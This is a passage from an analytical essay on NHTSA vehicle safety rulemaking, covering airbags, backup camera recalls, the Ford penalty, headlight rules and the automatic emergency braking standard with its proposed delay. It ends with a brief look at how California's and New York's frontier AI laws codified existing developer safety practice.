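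The ejection mitigation rule is meant to keep people from being thrown out through side windows, mainly in rollovers. It required somewhat more than the side impact rule, since many existing airbag curtains had to become larger, stay inflated longer and attach more firmly to the car. But NHTSA lowered the speed of one test from 24 to 20 kilometers an hour so that existing designs would need fewer changes. It also exempted convertibles after the manufacturers' association pointed out that the court in the 1972 Chrysler case had objected to standards that would eliminate them. When safety groups asked for the rule to cover sunroofs and rear windows, the agency said it lacked real-world data on ejections through them.

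NHTSA codified foreign practice when it regulated truck brakes. This has the same legal advantage as codifying domestic practice, because an American manufacturer can hardly call a brake impracticable when trucks elsewhere have used it for years. Codifying foreign practice also makes American rules depend on another country's willingness to go first.

The tire pressure rule developed differently. Two kinds of warning system were possible: a direct system, with a pressure sensor in each tire, and an indirect one, which uses the car's antilock brakes to detect a soft tire. NHTSA estimated that direct systems would save 124 lives a year and indirect ones 79, because an indirect system would warn drivers in only about half of all cases. But for a car that already had antilock brakes, the indirect system cost about $13 and the direct one $66.

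The White House budget office wanted to allow the cheaper, indirect system, arguing that this would encourage manufacturers to install antilock brakes in more cars. NHTSA replied that no manufacturer would spend $240 on antilock brakes to save $53 on a tire warning. The 2002 compromise allowed both systems for the first three years if the owner's manual disclosed that the indirect one might not work half the time.

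Safety groups and tire companies sued, and in 2003 a federal appeals court struck out the indirect option. Congress had ordered a system that detects when "a tire" is low, and indirect systems failed to do so too often to comply. NHTSA reissued the rule in 2005 without that option. The court could strengthen the rule because Congress had described the result it wanted and the better technology was already available. An objection from manufacturers that the costs could exceed the benefits would have had little chance against an explicit order from Congress.

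### Airbags, and the costs of waiting and forcing

NHTSA tried to require automatic protection in the early 1970s, but airbags did not become compulsory until the late 1990s. After the agency's 1972 defeat and the interlock affair, Congress barred it from spending money to enforce the restraint standard in 1978 and 1979, and the agency rescinded the standard in 1981. Congress reversed course in 1991 and required airbags for both front seats. The rule applied to 95 percent of new cars by model year 1997 and all of them after that, with light trucks following a year later. When the law passed, manufacturers already planned to install both airbags in 90 percent of passenger vehicles by model year 1995.

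Mashaw and Harfst think that this deference to the industry's timetable may well have led to more deaths. NHTSA estimated that airbags saved 2,473 lives in 2002, when many older cars still had none. By the same reasoning as for stability control, a rough estimate is that each year of delay in which almost no new cars had airbags led to at least about 2,500 avoidable deaths over those cars' time on the road.

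The estimate assumes that manufacturers in the 1970s could have built airbags as good as those of the 1990s, which is doubtful. But fewer people wore seat belts then, so airbags could have saved more lives. An earlier rule might still have produced few airbags, since manufacturers preferred automatic belts when they had the choice.

The early airbags also killed people. They inflated with a force that was dangerous to anyone sitting within about ten inches, such as a short driver or a child on the passenger side. Reports of such deaths began in 1994, and by May 2000 NHTSA had identified 158, including 92 children, and was reviewing another 38. Airbags saved far more people than that in 2002 alone. But some victims died in minor collisions they would otherwise have survived, and the death of a one-year-old girl in Idaho influenced the hearings in Congress more than the totals did.

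The history of airbags only partly supports what members of Congress concluded, that the government had forced the technology too early. Manufacturers were already installing airbags in large numbers in the early 1990s, so the 1991 law came close to a codifying mandate, though it did push them to equip the passenger side, where the children sat. NHTSA and the industry had known of the danger for decades. The agency pointed out that its standard allowed gentler designs, and manufacturers replied that its crash test required excessively powerful inflators. Waiting until a technology is common gives limited protection against a rare harm, which may appear only after the technology is in millions of cars. A test that included small people sitting close to the airbag would have helped, and Congress ordered one in 1998.

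### Has rulemaking really slowed?

Many legal scholars believe that court review and required analyses have slowed American rulemaking, a process they call ossification. Others dispute this, including Yackee and Yackee, who tested the idea in 2012 using the volume and speed of federal regulation from 1950 to 1990. Pierce replied the same year that ossification is real.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, challenged the account of NHTSA in testimony to Congress in 2013. He argued that the agency had kept issuing a substantial number of rules after its defeats, that recalls had not risen in response, and that only about 2 percent of its rules faced a court challenge. However, his own figures show that final rule documents fell from an average of 49 a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the next decade.

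Mashaw and Harfst answer that counting documents gives a minor amendment the same weight as an airbag mandate. NHTSA estimated how much its standards added to the cost of a model year 2001 car, and about 98 percent of the total came from standards already in effect by model year 1974 or from later improvements to two of them. Mashaw and Harfst also interpret the scarcity of lawsuits differently, since companies rarely sue an agency for requiring what they already do. Companies and others challenged the agency's rules 17 times in its first 20 years but only seven times in the next 30, and no major manufacturer brought any of those seven cases.

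Courts clearly affected how NHTSA wrote its rules, although the low number of lawsuits can't show this, since it would also be low if courts had never influenced the agency much. NHTSA exempted convertibles when a trade group cited an old court defeat, and it took care to distinguish its 1995 brake rule from the one that lost in *PACCAR*. Staff who spoke to Golden about the Reagan years still wanted to avoid another embarrassment like those of the 1970s.

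It is hard to say how much the courts slowed NHTSA's rulemaking. According to NHTSA, no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986, and the *PACCAR* decision came four years into that period. Hostile administrations and a powerful committee chairman, John Dingell, whose district included Ford's headquarters, could have caused much of the later slump even without the court rulings. The market had changed too. In 1966 people assumed that safety did not sell, but by the 2000s manufacturers were competing on it. When companies adopt safety equipment voluntarily, even an ambitious agency will write more rules that codify existing practice.

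Mashaw and Harfst doubt that crash ratings and voluntary agreements can fully replace mandatory safety standards, and they think more ambitious rules would require courts, presidents and Congress to treat NHTSA differently. When Congress set its deadlines, it could also have relaxed the statutory criteria, exempted safety rules from some of the required analysis, or postponed court review until companies had tried to comply. Postponing review might have mattered most for truck brakes, because by then the judges could have had the evidence they wanted from the trucks themselves.

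## What changes when common equipment becomes compulsory

The formula for attributable benefit counts only vehicles that would have lacked the equipment without the rule, but a codifying mandate also affects manufacturers that already install it. They can no longer choose a poor version or omit the equipment when money is short, and a fault in it can put them in breach of federal law.

### Cheaper cars and their buyers

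Manufacturers usually introduce safety equipment in expensive cars, where a few hundred dollars make little difference to the price, so the models that still lack it when a standard arrives tend to be cheap. NHTSA estimated that a vehicle without antilock brakes needed $479 of equipment to meet the stability control standard, which is about 3 percent of the price of a $15,000 car but less than 1 percent of the price of a $60,000 one.

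After the mandate, buyers of cheap cars can no longer save money by going without the equipment. Stability control mainly protects the people in the car, so one can object that buyers should decide how much to spend on their own safety. The objection is weaker for backup cameras, because going without one mostly endangers people outside the car. Children under five account for 31 percent of deaths in back-over crashes and people aged 70 or over for another 26 percent, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014).

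NHTSA expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have a backup camera by 2018 without a mandate. It estimated that equipping the other 27 percent would cost $546 million to $620 million a year but bring only $265 million to $396 million in benefits. The agency argued that not all the benefits could be expressed in money, since many victims are very young, old or disabled.

When the first buyer of a cheap car declines an option, later owners usually have to do without it too. A mandate therefore also protects people who buy the car secondhand ten years later and could not choose its equipment.

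### A minimum quality

Safety equipment can be common before a mandate and still work poorly. Before the camera rule, manufacturers sold several devices to help drivers back up, including sensors that warn of an obstacle. NHTSA compared them with cameras and found that systems using only sensors or mirrors had little or no measurable safety benefit. It expected systems that met its new standard to prevent 28 to 33 percent of back-over crashes. The standard requires that the driver be able to see an area behind the car, so sensors alone do not meet it. Without that requirement, a manufacturer could have put sensors in its cheapest models and advertised them as having a backing aid.

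A standard can also exclude cameras that work badly. In some Teslas, one software version left the screen blank for up to 11 seconds after the driver shifted into reverse, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed*. That is long enough to back out of most driveways. These cars would have counted as equipped in any measure of uptake, but they broke the standard's limit on how long the image may take to appear. Tesla began sending out corrected software in April 2026.

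### Keeping the equipment in the car

Without a mandate, a manufacturer can make standard equipment optional again or stop offering it. American car sales collapsed just as the stability control rule was coming into effect, and a company losing money on every small car might have been tempted to save $111 or more per car by leaving the system out. The phase-in limited how many cars a company could sell without it, and from model year 2012 every car had to have it. Because the rule was in place, we can't know how many companies would otherwise have dropped the system.

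Equipment can disappear quickly once it is no longer required. After the *PACCAR* decision, one manufacturer nearly stopped making antilock brake systems for trucks. But truck makers had bought those systems mostly because of the standard, so they had more reason to drop them than a car maker would have to drop equipment it had chosen itself.

An agency can rescind a mandate, but under *State Farm* it has to give a court good reasons for doing so, while a manufacturer can change its options list whenever it likes.

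### Camera recalls

Once a standard specifies how equipment must work, a failure can violate the standard as well as inconvenience the owner. Backup cameras have become the main example. Systems for preventing back-over crashes caused more American recalls by volume in 2025 than anything else, according to F&I and Showroom's *Backup Cameras Causing Concern* (2026).

The largest camera recall between 2024 and 2026 appears to be one that Ford announced in September 2025. It covered 1.9 million vehicles worldwide, from model years 2015 to 2019, whose cameras could show inverted, distorted or blank images. Ford knew of 44,123 warranty claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Ford Recalls 1.9 Million Vehicles Over Faulty Rear-View Camera* (2025). SlashGear's *Ford Recall Expands To 1.4M Vehicles From Mustangs To Rangers And More* puts the American share at 1,456,417 vehicles. In October Ford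 announced another recall, of 1,448,655 vehicles according to Naumkin (2025) in *Ford issues largest U.S. recall for rearview camera defect*. Despite that title, this is slightly below September's American count.

The faults have varied causes:

- **Overheating.** In 849,310 Ford Broncos and Edges, a component of the infotainment system could overheat and shut down, leaving no image, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ford recalls 1.74 million cars over camera issues, posing safety risk* (2026).
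- **Flipped images.** Ford recalled another 889,950 vehicles at the same time because the picture could appear inverted. It knew of no accidents or injuries from either fault.
- **Frozen images.** A software error could freeze or blank the picture in 1.02 million Toyota, Lexus and Subaru vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota to Recall 1.02M US Vehicles Over Rear Camera Flaw* (2025).
- **Missing images.** Stellantis recalled almost 850,000 vehicles in August 2026 because a software problem could keep the image from appearing, according to News 12's *Almost 850,000 Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles recalled over rearview camera* (2026).

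Manufacturers can fix some of these faults by sending new software to the car, as Tesla did. Others require a visit to the dealer. WardsAuto counted more than a dozen camera recalls in 2025 by the time of Ford's October announcement, and some repeated earlier recalls whose repairs had not worked. In May 2026 nearly 7 million vehicles on American roads had an unrepaired camera recall, according to data from the vehicle history company Carfax, reported in Insurance Journal's *Nearly 7M Cars Have Unfixed Backup Camera Recalls* (2026).

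### The penalty against Ford

The most expensive camera case so far began with an earlier fault in model year 2020 vehicles, including the F-150 pickup. A poor electrical connection on a circuit board inside the camera could blank or distort the image. NHTSA's *Rearview Camera FMVSS 111 Noncompliance* (2021) gives the chronology. Ford noticed warranty claims between February and April 2020, and an internal review group took up the matter on May 12. NHTSA's test center spotted a trend in early July, and the agency contacted Ford the next day. In August Ford showed the agency data with high failure rates for certain models. Ford recalled 620,246 vehicles on September 23, about 19 weeks after the internal review began.

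A manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of learning of it (Krisher, 2024, *Ford slapped with $165 million fine after botched rearview camera recall*). In 2021 NHTSA began investigating whether Ford had acted quickly enough and recalled enough vehicles. Ford added about 24,000 vehicles in further recalls in 2022 and 2024.

In November 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order, or negotiated settlement, with Ford that included a civil penalty of $165 million. Only Takata, which made faulty airbag inflators, had received a larger penalty from the agency. Ford had to pay $65 million at once and spend $45 million on improvements such as a laboratory for testing electronics and a system for tracing parts to individual vehicles. The agency deferred the other $55 million. The order also put an independent monitor over Ford's recall work for at least three years and required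 the company to check whether its recalls of the previous three years had covered enough vehicles.

NHTSA found that Ford had recalled the vehicles too late and given the agency inaccurate or incomplete information. Krisher adds that Ford had failed to file required quarterly reports. Ford disagreed with the findings but accepted the order to settle the matter, according to Carscoops (2024).

The order may also have sped up repairs. In the year to September 2024, Ford fixed about 5,900 of the vehicles it recalled in 2020. It fixed about 34,800 the next year, during which the order took effect. That brought the total to 509,793, or 82 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 20V575* (2025). About 110,000 vehicles were still unrepaired five years after the recall.

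### What NHTSA could have done without the camera standard

The penalty was based entirely on how Ford handled the recall. Manufacturers must recall vehicles for safety defects as well as for breaches of a standard, so NHTSA could probably have obtained the repairs, the money and the monitor even if no standard had required cameras.

Ford's September 2025 recall supports this. It includes model year 2015 vehicles, which Ford built before the phase-in of the camera requirement began in May 2016. The requirement did not apply to those vehicles, so Ford presumably recalled them for a defect rather than for noncompliance.

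The standard does make it easier to establish that a recall is due. Without it, a manufacturer accused of a defect could argue that a car with a dead camera is no more dangerous than a car sold without one. That argument no longer works once every new car must have a working camera. NHTSA had 15 complaints and no reports of crashes or injuries when it opened its investigation of Ford, but the company had already reported the fault as a violation of Standard No. 111, which contains the camera requirement. The advantage is probably greatest for lesser faults, such as an image that arrives late, because the agency can easily time the delay but might struggle to prove that it is dangerous.

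A standard also lets NHTSA test new models for violations before owners complain. The agency needs a standard to stop a manufacturer from selling cars without backup cameras, because its power over defects applies to equipment that fails.

The danger from recalled cameras is probably small relative to the number of vehicles recalled. NHTSA estimated that cameras would save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle had one. The 7 million vehicles with unrepaired recalls are about 2.4 percent of those on the road. If none of their cameras ever worked, the loss would be roughly one or two lives a year, and many of the faults are intermittent. That figure could be too low, though, because a driver who relies on the screen may trust a frozen picture of an empty driveway, which could make a faulty camera worse than none.

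Mashaw and Harfst are even more skeptical, arguing that recalls in general have no demonstrable effect on overall safety. If they are right, making camera failures illegal matters mainly because it encourages manufacturers to build better cameras in the first place. The recalls of 2025 and 2026 don't suggest that this has worked very well.

### Old standards and new designs

The main drawback of writing existing technology into law is that the law may exclude something better. Headlights are the best-documented case. An adaptive headlight has dozens of small lamps that a computer switches on and off separately. It can light the road as brightly as a high beam while leaving a darker patch around an oncoming car. Drivers in Europe and Japan widely adopted these headlights in the 2010s, according to *Keeping Auto Safety Regulations Current In a Rapidly Evolving Technology Landscape*, a commentary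 from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank.

American manufacturers could not follow because Standard No. 108 incorporates technical standards that the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) published in the 1960s. Those standards assume that a headlight has one high beam and one low beam. Toyota asked NHTSA to change the rule in 2013. The industry argued that the existing provisions on automatic beam switching already allowed adaptive headlights, but the agency disagreed. SAE wrote a new technical standard for adaptive headlights in 2016, and NHTSA proposed a rule based on it in 2018. The agency did not permit the headlights until February 2022, and it requires them to pass its own tests.

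Some caution was reasonable, since a headlight that dazzles other drivers endangers people who never chose it. But NHTSA took five years just to make a proposal, while other countries gained experience with the technology.

Camera mirrors, which European drivers have been able to buy since 2016, have faced a similar obstacle. The federal standard requires a flat outside mirror on the driver's side of a passenger car, and NHTSA kept that requirement when it added the backup camera rule to the same standard in 2014. A car can therefore use a camera and screen to show the area behind it but must still have glass mirrors for the view along its sides.

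The camera rule is more flexible than the mirror rule because it specifies an area that the driver must be able to see. NHTSA expected manufacturers to use video "in the near term", but a future device that shows the same area could also comply. The rule is still written for a driver who looks at a picture, so a car that detected a child and braked by itself would still need to provide one.

Mandates that codify existing technology seem especially likely to cause this problem, since regulators design the test around products already on sale. NHTSA often incorporates a particular edition of an industry standard, which stays in the regulation even after the industry revises the standard. Reason Foundation counts 257 such technical standards in NHTSA's rules, half of them written before 1980. It also cites an NHTSA estimate that up to 45 percent of the agency's safety standards may hinder automated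 vehicles.

Reason Foundation proposes copying a law on all-terrain vehicles. When the industry revises its standard, the Consumer Product Safety Commission has 120 days to begin updating its own rule or reject the revision. A similar deadline might have brought NHTSA's headlight proposal forward by a year or so, since SAE published its standard in 2016. It would not have shortened the wait of more than three years between the proposal and the final rule.

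### Whether manufacturers aim for the minimum

A legal minimum could also discourage improvement less directly, if manufacturers treat it as a target. They sometimes choose the cheapest way to comply. When NHTSA let them decide how to provide automatic restraints, they preferred automatic belts to airbags. The White House's tire pressure compromise would have given them a similar choice between a cheap system and a more reliable one.

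In other cases manufacturers have gone well beyond what the law requires. Kahane's study of lives saved includes improvements that no standard required, and stability control spread ahead of its phase-in schedule. Many cars now have cameras that show more than the area behind the vehicle.

The difference may depend on what buyers can see. A wide view on a large screen helps sell a car, but few buyers will time how long the image takes to appear, and none can tell whether the camera will still work in five years. The Toyota recall fits this explanation. The recalled cars had an elaborate system, the Panoramic View Monitor, but its picture could freeze or go blank in reverse, which failed the basic requirement. A minimum is probably most useful for qualities that buyers cannot judge for themselves.

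Consumer ratings can make some of those qualities visible. As Mashaw and Harfst describe, NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program gives cars up to five stars based on crash tests and lists their optional safety features. Ratings are not binding, so the agency can raise the requirements for five stars without having to show that every manufacturer can meet them. Private organizations can move even faster. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the sister organization of the Highway Loss Data Institute, has repeatedly tightened the criteria for its safety awards without a change in the law.

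Ratings give manufacturers a reason to exceed the minimum, but only for models whose buyers care about ratings. A company can keep selling a cheap car with a poor rating to buyers who care mostly about price. If a standard requires the equipment, those buyers get it anyway.

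## Rules that demand more than existing systems deliver

NHTSA's rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB) requires the technology to work much better than it does in most cars, although nearly all manufacturers already install it. An AEB system uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent crash, then applies the brakes if the driver has not, or brakes harder if the driver has braked too gently. About 90 percent of the new light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB, two years before NHTSA made it compulsory. By voluntary uptake alone, the rule looks even more like a codifying mandate than the 2007 stability control standard. Manufacturers went to court to overturn it, and in November 2026 NHTSA proposed a two-year delay because it was no longer sure they could comply.

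### The voluntary commitment of 2016

In January 2016 Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, and two consumer groups petitioned the agency to require automatic emergency braking. In March, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety instead announced that twenty manufacturers, with more than 99 percent of the American market, had voluntarily committed to installing the technology. Public Citizen's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* objects that NHTSA negotiated the deal behind closed doors, that nobody could enforce it, and that it allowed weak versions of the technology. NHTSA's failure to answer the petition within the 120-day limit led to the lawsuit. The agency denied the petition in January 2017 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017).

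The companies promised to make low-speed AEB standard on nearly all their light vehicles by September 1, 2022. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the system had to warn the driver and reduce the car's speed in certain rear-end crash tests. A car could therefore meet the commitment even if it hit the vehicle in front, as long as it slowed down first. The commitment did not cover speeds above 25 mph, where the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur. It also left out the heaviest passenger vehicles, according to The Brake Report.

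Manufacturers adopted automatic emergency braking (AEB) quickly. In model year 2017, only four of the 20 manufacturers had made AEB standard on more than half of their vehicles, according to NHTSA. NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking* reports that ten companies put it in more than half of the vehicles they built in the year to August 2018. Two years later, ten were installing it in every new passenger vehicle. By the end of 2023, all 20 had it in at least 95 percent of their vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report.

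The companies more or less kept their promise if the deadline is read as August 31, 2023, the target date in NHTSA's 2020 update. That date presumably counts the whole production year that began in September 2022. The Highway Loss Data Institute's lower figure of 78 percent for model year 2023 is a share of model lines, not of sales.

The commitment was much less successful at ensuring that the brakes worked well. NHTSA's five-star ratings program has included AEB tests since model year 2018, and about 65 percent of model year 2022 vehicles met its tests for avoiding another vehicle. More than a quarter of the cars with AEB therefore did not meet tests that were easier than the one NHTSA was about to write.

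### What the 2024 standard requires

In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic emergency braking on all new passenger vehicles and to set minimum performance standards, but let the agency choose the level of performance. NHTSA proposed a rule in June 2023 and issued it in May 2024 as Standard No. 127. The standard applies to vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded. The agency used its general powers under the 1966 Act to require that the system also brake for pedestrians.

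The main tests take place on a track, where the car approaches a dummy vehicle and must stop or slow down without touching it. The speeds depend on whether the test driver brakes:

| Vehicle ahead | No braking by the driver | Driver brakes too gently |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 to 50 mph | 43 to 62 mph |
| Moving more slowly | 25 to 50 mph | 43 to 62 mph |

In another test, both vehicles travel at 31 or 50 mph, as little as 12 meters apart, and the one in front brakes.

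The pedestrian tests use a mannequin that crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it. In one version it steps out from behind parked vehicles. NHTSA runs the tests in daylight and in darkness, with low beams and with high beams. Seventy-seven percent of pedestrian deaths occur in darkness. The car must avoid any contact in these tests too.

The system must also brake for other vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, including at speeds where NHTSA does not test whether it avoids the collision. Two further tests check that the car does not brake sharply for no reason. Manufacturers may not install a switch solely to turn AEB off, except for law enforcement, but a towing mode may disable it.

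High speeds make these tests much harder. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about four times as much distance to brake to a stop from 50 mph as from 25. The system has to recognize the danger from much farther away, when the object looks smaller and the driver might still steer around it. Engineers can make the system react earlier, but it will then tend to brake more often for harmless things.

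### How many existing cars would pass

NHTSA defended the standard as practicable by citing tests of model year 2019 and 2020 vehicles. Many of these cars repeatedly avoided the dummy vehicle and the mannequin, even at speeds above those in NHTSA's test procedures at the time. These results are good evidence that the technology could improve, but a car must pass every test in the standard, including those in darkness.

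The agency's cost estimate is a better guide to the pass rate. It assumes that all new vehicles will need better software, at $282 million a year, and that 5 percent will need an additional radar, at $72 million. NHTSA may have applied the software cost to every vehicle for simplicity, since a few models might have passed as they were. Still, it evidently expected almost no existing system to meet the standard unchanged, compared with a 98 percent pass rate for stability control in 2007.

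A rule with a low pass rate is not necessarily expensive. With about 16 million new vehicles a year, NHTSA's figures work out to about $18 of software per vehicle and $90 for each extra radar. The $354 million total is well below the $985 million the agency estimated for stability control, even before adjusting for inflation. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. It estimated net benefits of $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion and a cost of $550,000 to $680,000 per life saved, counting injuries as fractions of a life.

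These estimates depend on 95 percent of vehicles needing only software changes. Software is cheap because a company can write it once and copy it into millions of cars. If most cars needed new sensors or brakes, the cost would be several times higher, and manufacturers would have to wait for the next redesign of each model.

### The manufacturers' objections

Manufacturers said they supported automatic emergency braking but objected to how strict the requirements were. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and others, argued that no car could reliably avoid all contact at the required speeds. It warned of unnecessary braking, unstable cars and drivers losing control over their own vehicles. Companies also disputed NHTSA's assumption that most cars already had the hardware, and asked for up to eight years to comply.

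Several of them wanted NHTSA to follow UN Regulation No. 152 on AEB. Others suggested a compromise requiring cars to avoid contact at low and middle speeds but, at higher speeds, only to slow down enough to prevent serious injury. Suppliers were divided. Luminar and Adasky, which make sensors, said that current technology could meet the no-contact requirement, while ZF, Aptiv and Hyundai Mobis said it could not. Sensor makers would profit from a strict rule, so their confidence needs discounting too.

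The no-contact requirement is harder to meet than it may sound because a manufacturer has to certify that every car it sells would pass. If a system avoids the mannequin in 99 runs out of 100, and a single collision counts as a failure, its chance of getting through 50 runs is only about 60 percent. A company that wants to avoid a recall has to build a system considerably more reliable than one that passes only some of the time.

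The warning about false braking also has some basis. NHTSA opened an investigation of Freightliner trucks in 2023 after complaints that AEB activated with nothing in the road, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* (2026). Some trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. There were only 18 complaints, though, and heavy trucks differ considerably from cars.

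NHTSA gave the manufacturers some of what they wanted. It extended the deadline from three years (four for some of the pedestrian tests) to about five, which gave most companies until September 1, 2029, and small ones until 2030. It also capped the speeds at which the system must operate, which the proposal had not done, and added the cost of the extra radars to its estimates. But it kept the requirement to avoid contact, which safety groups generally supported. Many of those groups also wanted tests at higher speeds and tests with cyclists and wheelchair users.

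NHTSA also had to explain why it needed a rule when ratings and the voluntary commitment had already spread AEB widely. It pointed out that only about 70 percent of vehicles had stability control or backup cameras while those technologies were part of its ratings program. This is weak evidence that uptake would have stopped there, since it was still rising when the agency intervened. The argument about performance is stronger, because buyers cannot test AEB on a pedestrian at night.

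### From the lawsuit to the proposed delay

The Alliance, Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Scuderia Cameron Glickenhaus asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule (NHTSA, 2025). In November 2024 the agency made small changes and rejected their other requests. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the decision disastrous. On January 17, 2025, the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard (National Law Review, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). President Trump took office three days later and ordered a review of pending regulations. The court put the case on hold in February at the Transportation Department's request.

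NHTSA similarly delayed changes to its consumer ratings. It had planned to add pedestrian AEB and stricter braking tests to its five-star program for model year 2026, but in September 2025 it postponed them by a year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. The Alliance had complained that the agency had not published the pedestrian test procedures, and that very few vehicles would qualify for the top ratings under the original schedule. Manufacturers had an interest in saying that few vehicles would qualify, but the claim is further evidence that ordinary AEB systems were far from meeting NHTSA's targets.

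On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for the mandatory automatic emergency braking standard to September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 vehicles had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In the proposal, NHTSA warns that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so be barred from selling them.

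Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, arguing that manufacturers already had more than five years and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. The 90 percent figure doesn't show that those cars are ready for the rule, since most of their systems would fail it. The group also finds it odd that the Transportation Department is speeding up the approval of automated vehicles, which depend on automatic braking, while giving ordinary cars more time. Center for Auto Safety's *The Auto Industry Fights Against Safety* contrasts the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have put into automated vehicles with about $1 billion for better AEB. These comparisons show that the industry has money and engineers to spare, but a robotaxi can carry sensors that would be too expensive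 for a family car.

It is hard to tell how much of NHTSA's change of mind comes from the new tests and how much from the new administration. The announcement does not give the number of vehicles tested or the number that passed. By September 2025, more than a year before it publicly cited the tests, the agency had already said it was planning a two-year extension.

As of December 2026, the delay is only a proposal, despite the announcement's title, and the legal deadline is still September 2029. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal's publication in the Federal Register. The lawsuit is still pending. A House bill, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, would prevent any deadline later than September 1, 2029.

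If NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year is right, a two-year delay could lead to up to about 720 more deaths over the affected vehicles' lifetimes. The number would be smaller if many cars met the standard early, as NHTSA expected in 2024 because of manufacturers' redesign schedules. It would also be smaller if some manufacturers could not have met the 2029 deadline anyway. In that case, keeping the deadline would leave fewer new models on sale, and some buyers would keep older cars with worse brakes or none of this equipment.

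NHTSA is also asking for comments on whether the standard is practicable and how often cars brake unnecessarily. Bozzella welcomed the proposal but wants substantial changes to the requirements. Those changes could matter more than the two-year delay, because a weaker test would apply to every car built under it.

### Stability control for heavy vehicles

NHTSA's 2015 standard for heavy vehicles, No. 136, is almost the reverse of the AEB rule. It requires stability control on large buses and on truck tractors, which pull semitrailers. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems for Heavy Vehicles*, only 33.9 percent of new truck tractors would have had the system in 2018 without the rule. Another 21.3 percent would have had roll stability control, a simpler system that helps prevent rollovers but does less against other losses of control.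 The agency expected 80 percent of large buses to have full stability control.

Suppliers already sold working stability control systems for truck tractors, but few new tractors had them, mainly because few buyers had chosen them. NHTSA gave manufacturers two years to equip ordinary three-axle tractors, since stability control was readily available for them. It allowed four years for other tractors and for the lighter of the buses covered. The rule did force technology for a small part of the market, because some of those buses had hydraulic brakes, for which few systems existed. NHTSA hoped the rule would encourage suppliers to develop more.

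The required test is fairly simple. The vehicle enters a curve with a radius of 150 feet at 30 mph or somewhat faster, and the system must slow it to 29 mph within three seconds and 28 mph within four. NHTSA first proposed a more complicated maneuver that also tested part of the system's ability to keep a vehicle from spinning, but dropped it after many commenters objected to the time and equipment it needed. The standard still requires systems to be able to correct a vehicle that turns too much or too little, but it has no performance test for either. Manufacturers could also use the curve test to show compliance with the United Nations rules for trucks and buses.

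NHTSA's cost estimate implies that nearly every existing system would pass. The agency expected manufacturers to build 150,000 tractors a year. About 67,000 of them would have had no stability system and needed one, at $585 each. Another 32,000 or so would have had roll stability control and needed a $194 upgrade. Adding $269 for each of 440 buses gives $45.6 million, which matches NHTSA's total. That total includes nothing for vehicles that already had full stability control, so the agency must have assumed that those vehicles would need no changes.

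NHTSA considered requiring only roll stability control, which would have been cheaper and slightly more cost-effective. It chose the full system because that would prevent more crashes and bring much larger net benefits. It expected the rule to save 40 to 49 lives a year, with net benefits of $312 million to $525 million.

### Uptake and pass rate compared

| Rule | Voluntary uptake | Pass rate of existing systems |
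|---|---|---|
| Automatic restraints, early 1970s | Almost none | Too few systems to measure |
| Stability control for light vehicles, 2007 | 71% planned for model year 2011 | 98% |
| Stability control for truck tractors, 2015 | 34% expected in 2018 | Close to 100%, judging by NHTSA's costs |
| AEB, 2024 | About 90% in 2022 | Close to zero, judging by NHTSA's costs |

The AEB rule was more ambitious than the truck rule when judged by pass rates. Uptake alone would make the truck rule look much more ambitious and the AEB rule look like a codification of existing practice. Truck makers had to install a known product in many more vehicles, while car makers have to improve a product they already install in nearly all of theirs. The 2007 standard is the clearest case of codification in the table because it is the only one that scores high on both measures.

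The costs also fall on different companies. NHTSA estimated that a truck maker that had already adopted stability control would pay nothing extra for the equipment. Under the AEB rule, about 80 percent of the estimated cost is for software that every car needs, so even the companies that adopted AEB first have to pay. This helps explain why the industry sued.

NHTSA could have written a codifying rule for the same device, requiring only what the 2016 commitment did. Nearly all existing systems would presumably have passed, and the rule would have changed only the last few percent of new vehicles. Manufacturers would have had little to object to, but the standard would have done almost nothing for pedestrians at night. NHTSA could still move in that direction by allowing contact at higher speeds in response to the current comments. The pass rate would then rise without any improvement in the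 cars, and voluntary uptake would not change.

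## How closely frontier AI laws match what leading developers already did

California's legislature presented its frontier AI law as a codification of existing practice. In a finding at the start of the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it said that the major developers had already made it an industry best practice to write, use and publish safety frameworks. It added that some developers still reported too little or too inconsistently, so the state had to require standardized reports. New York's legislature copied the finding almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

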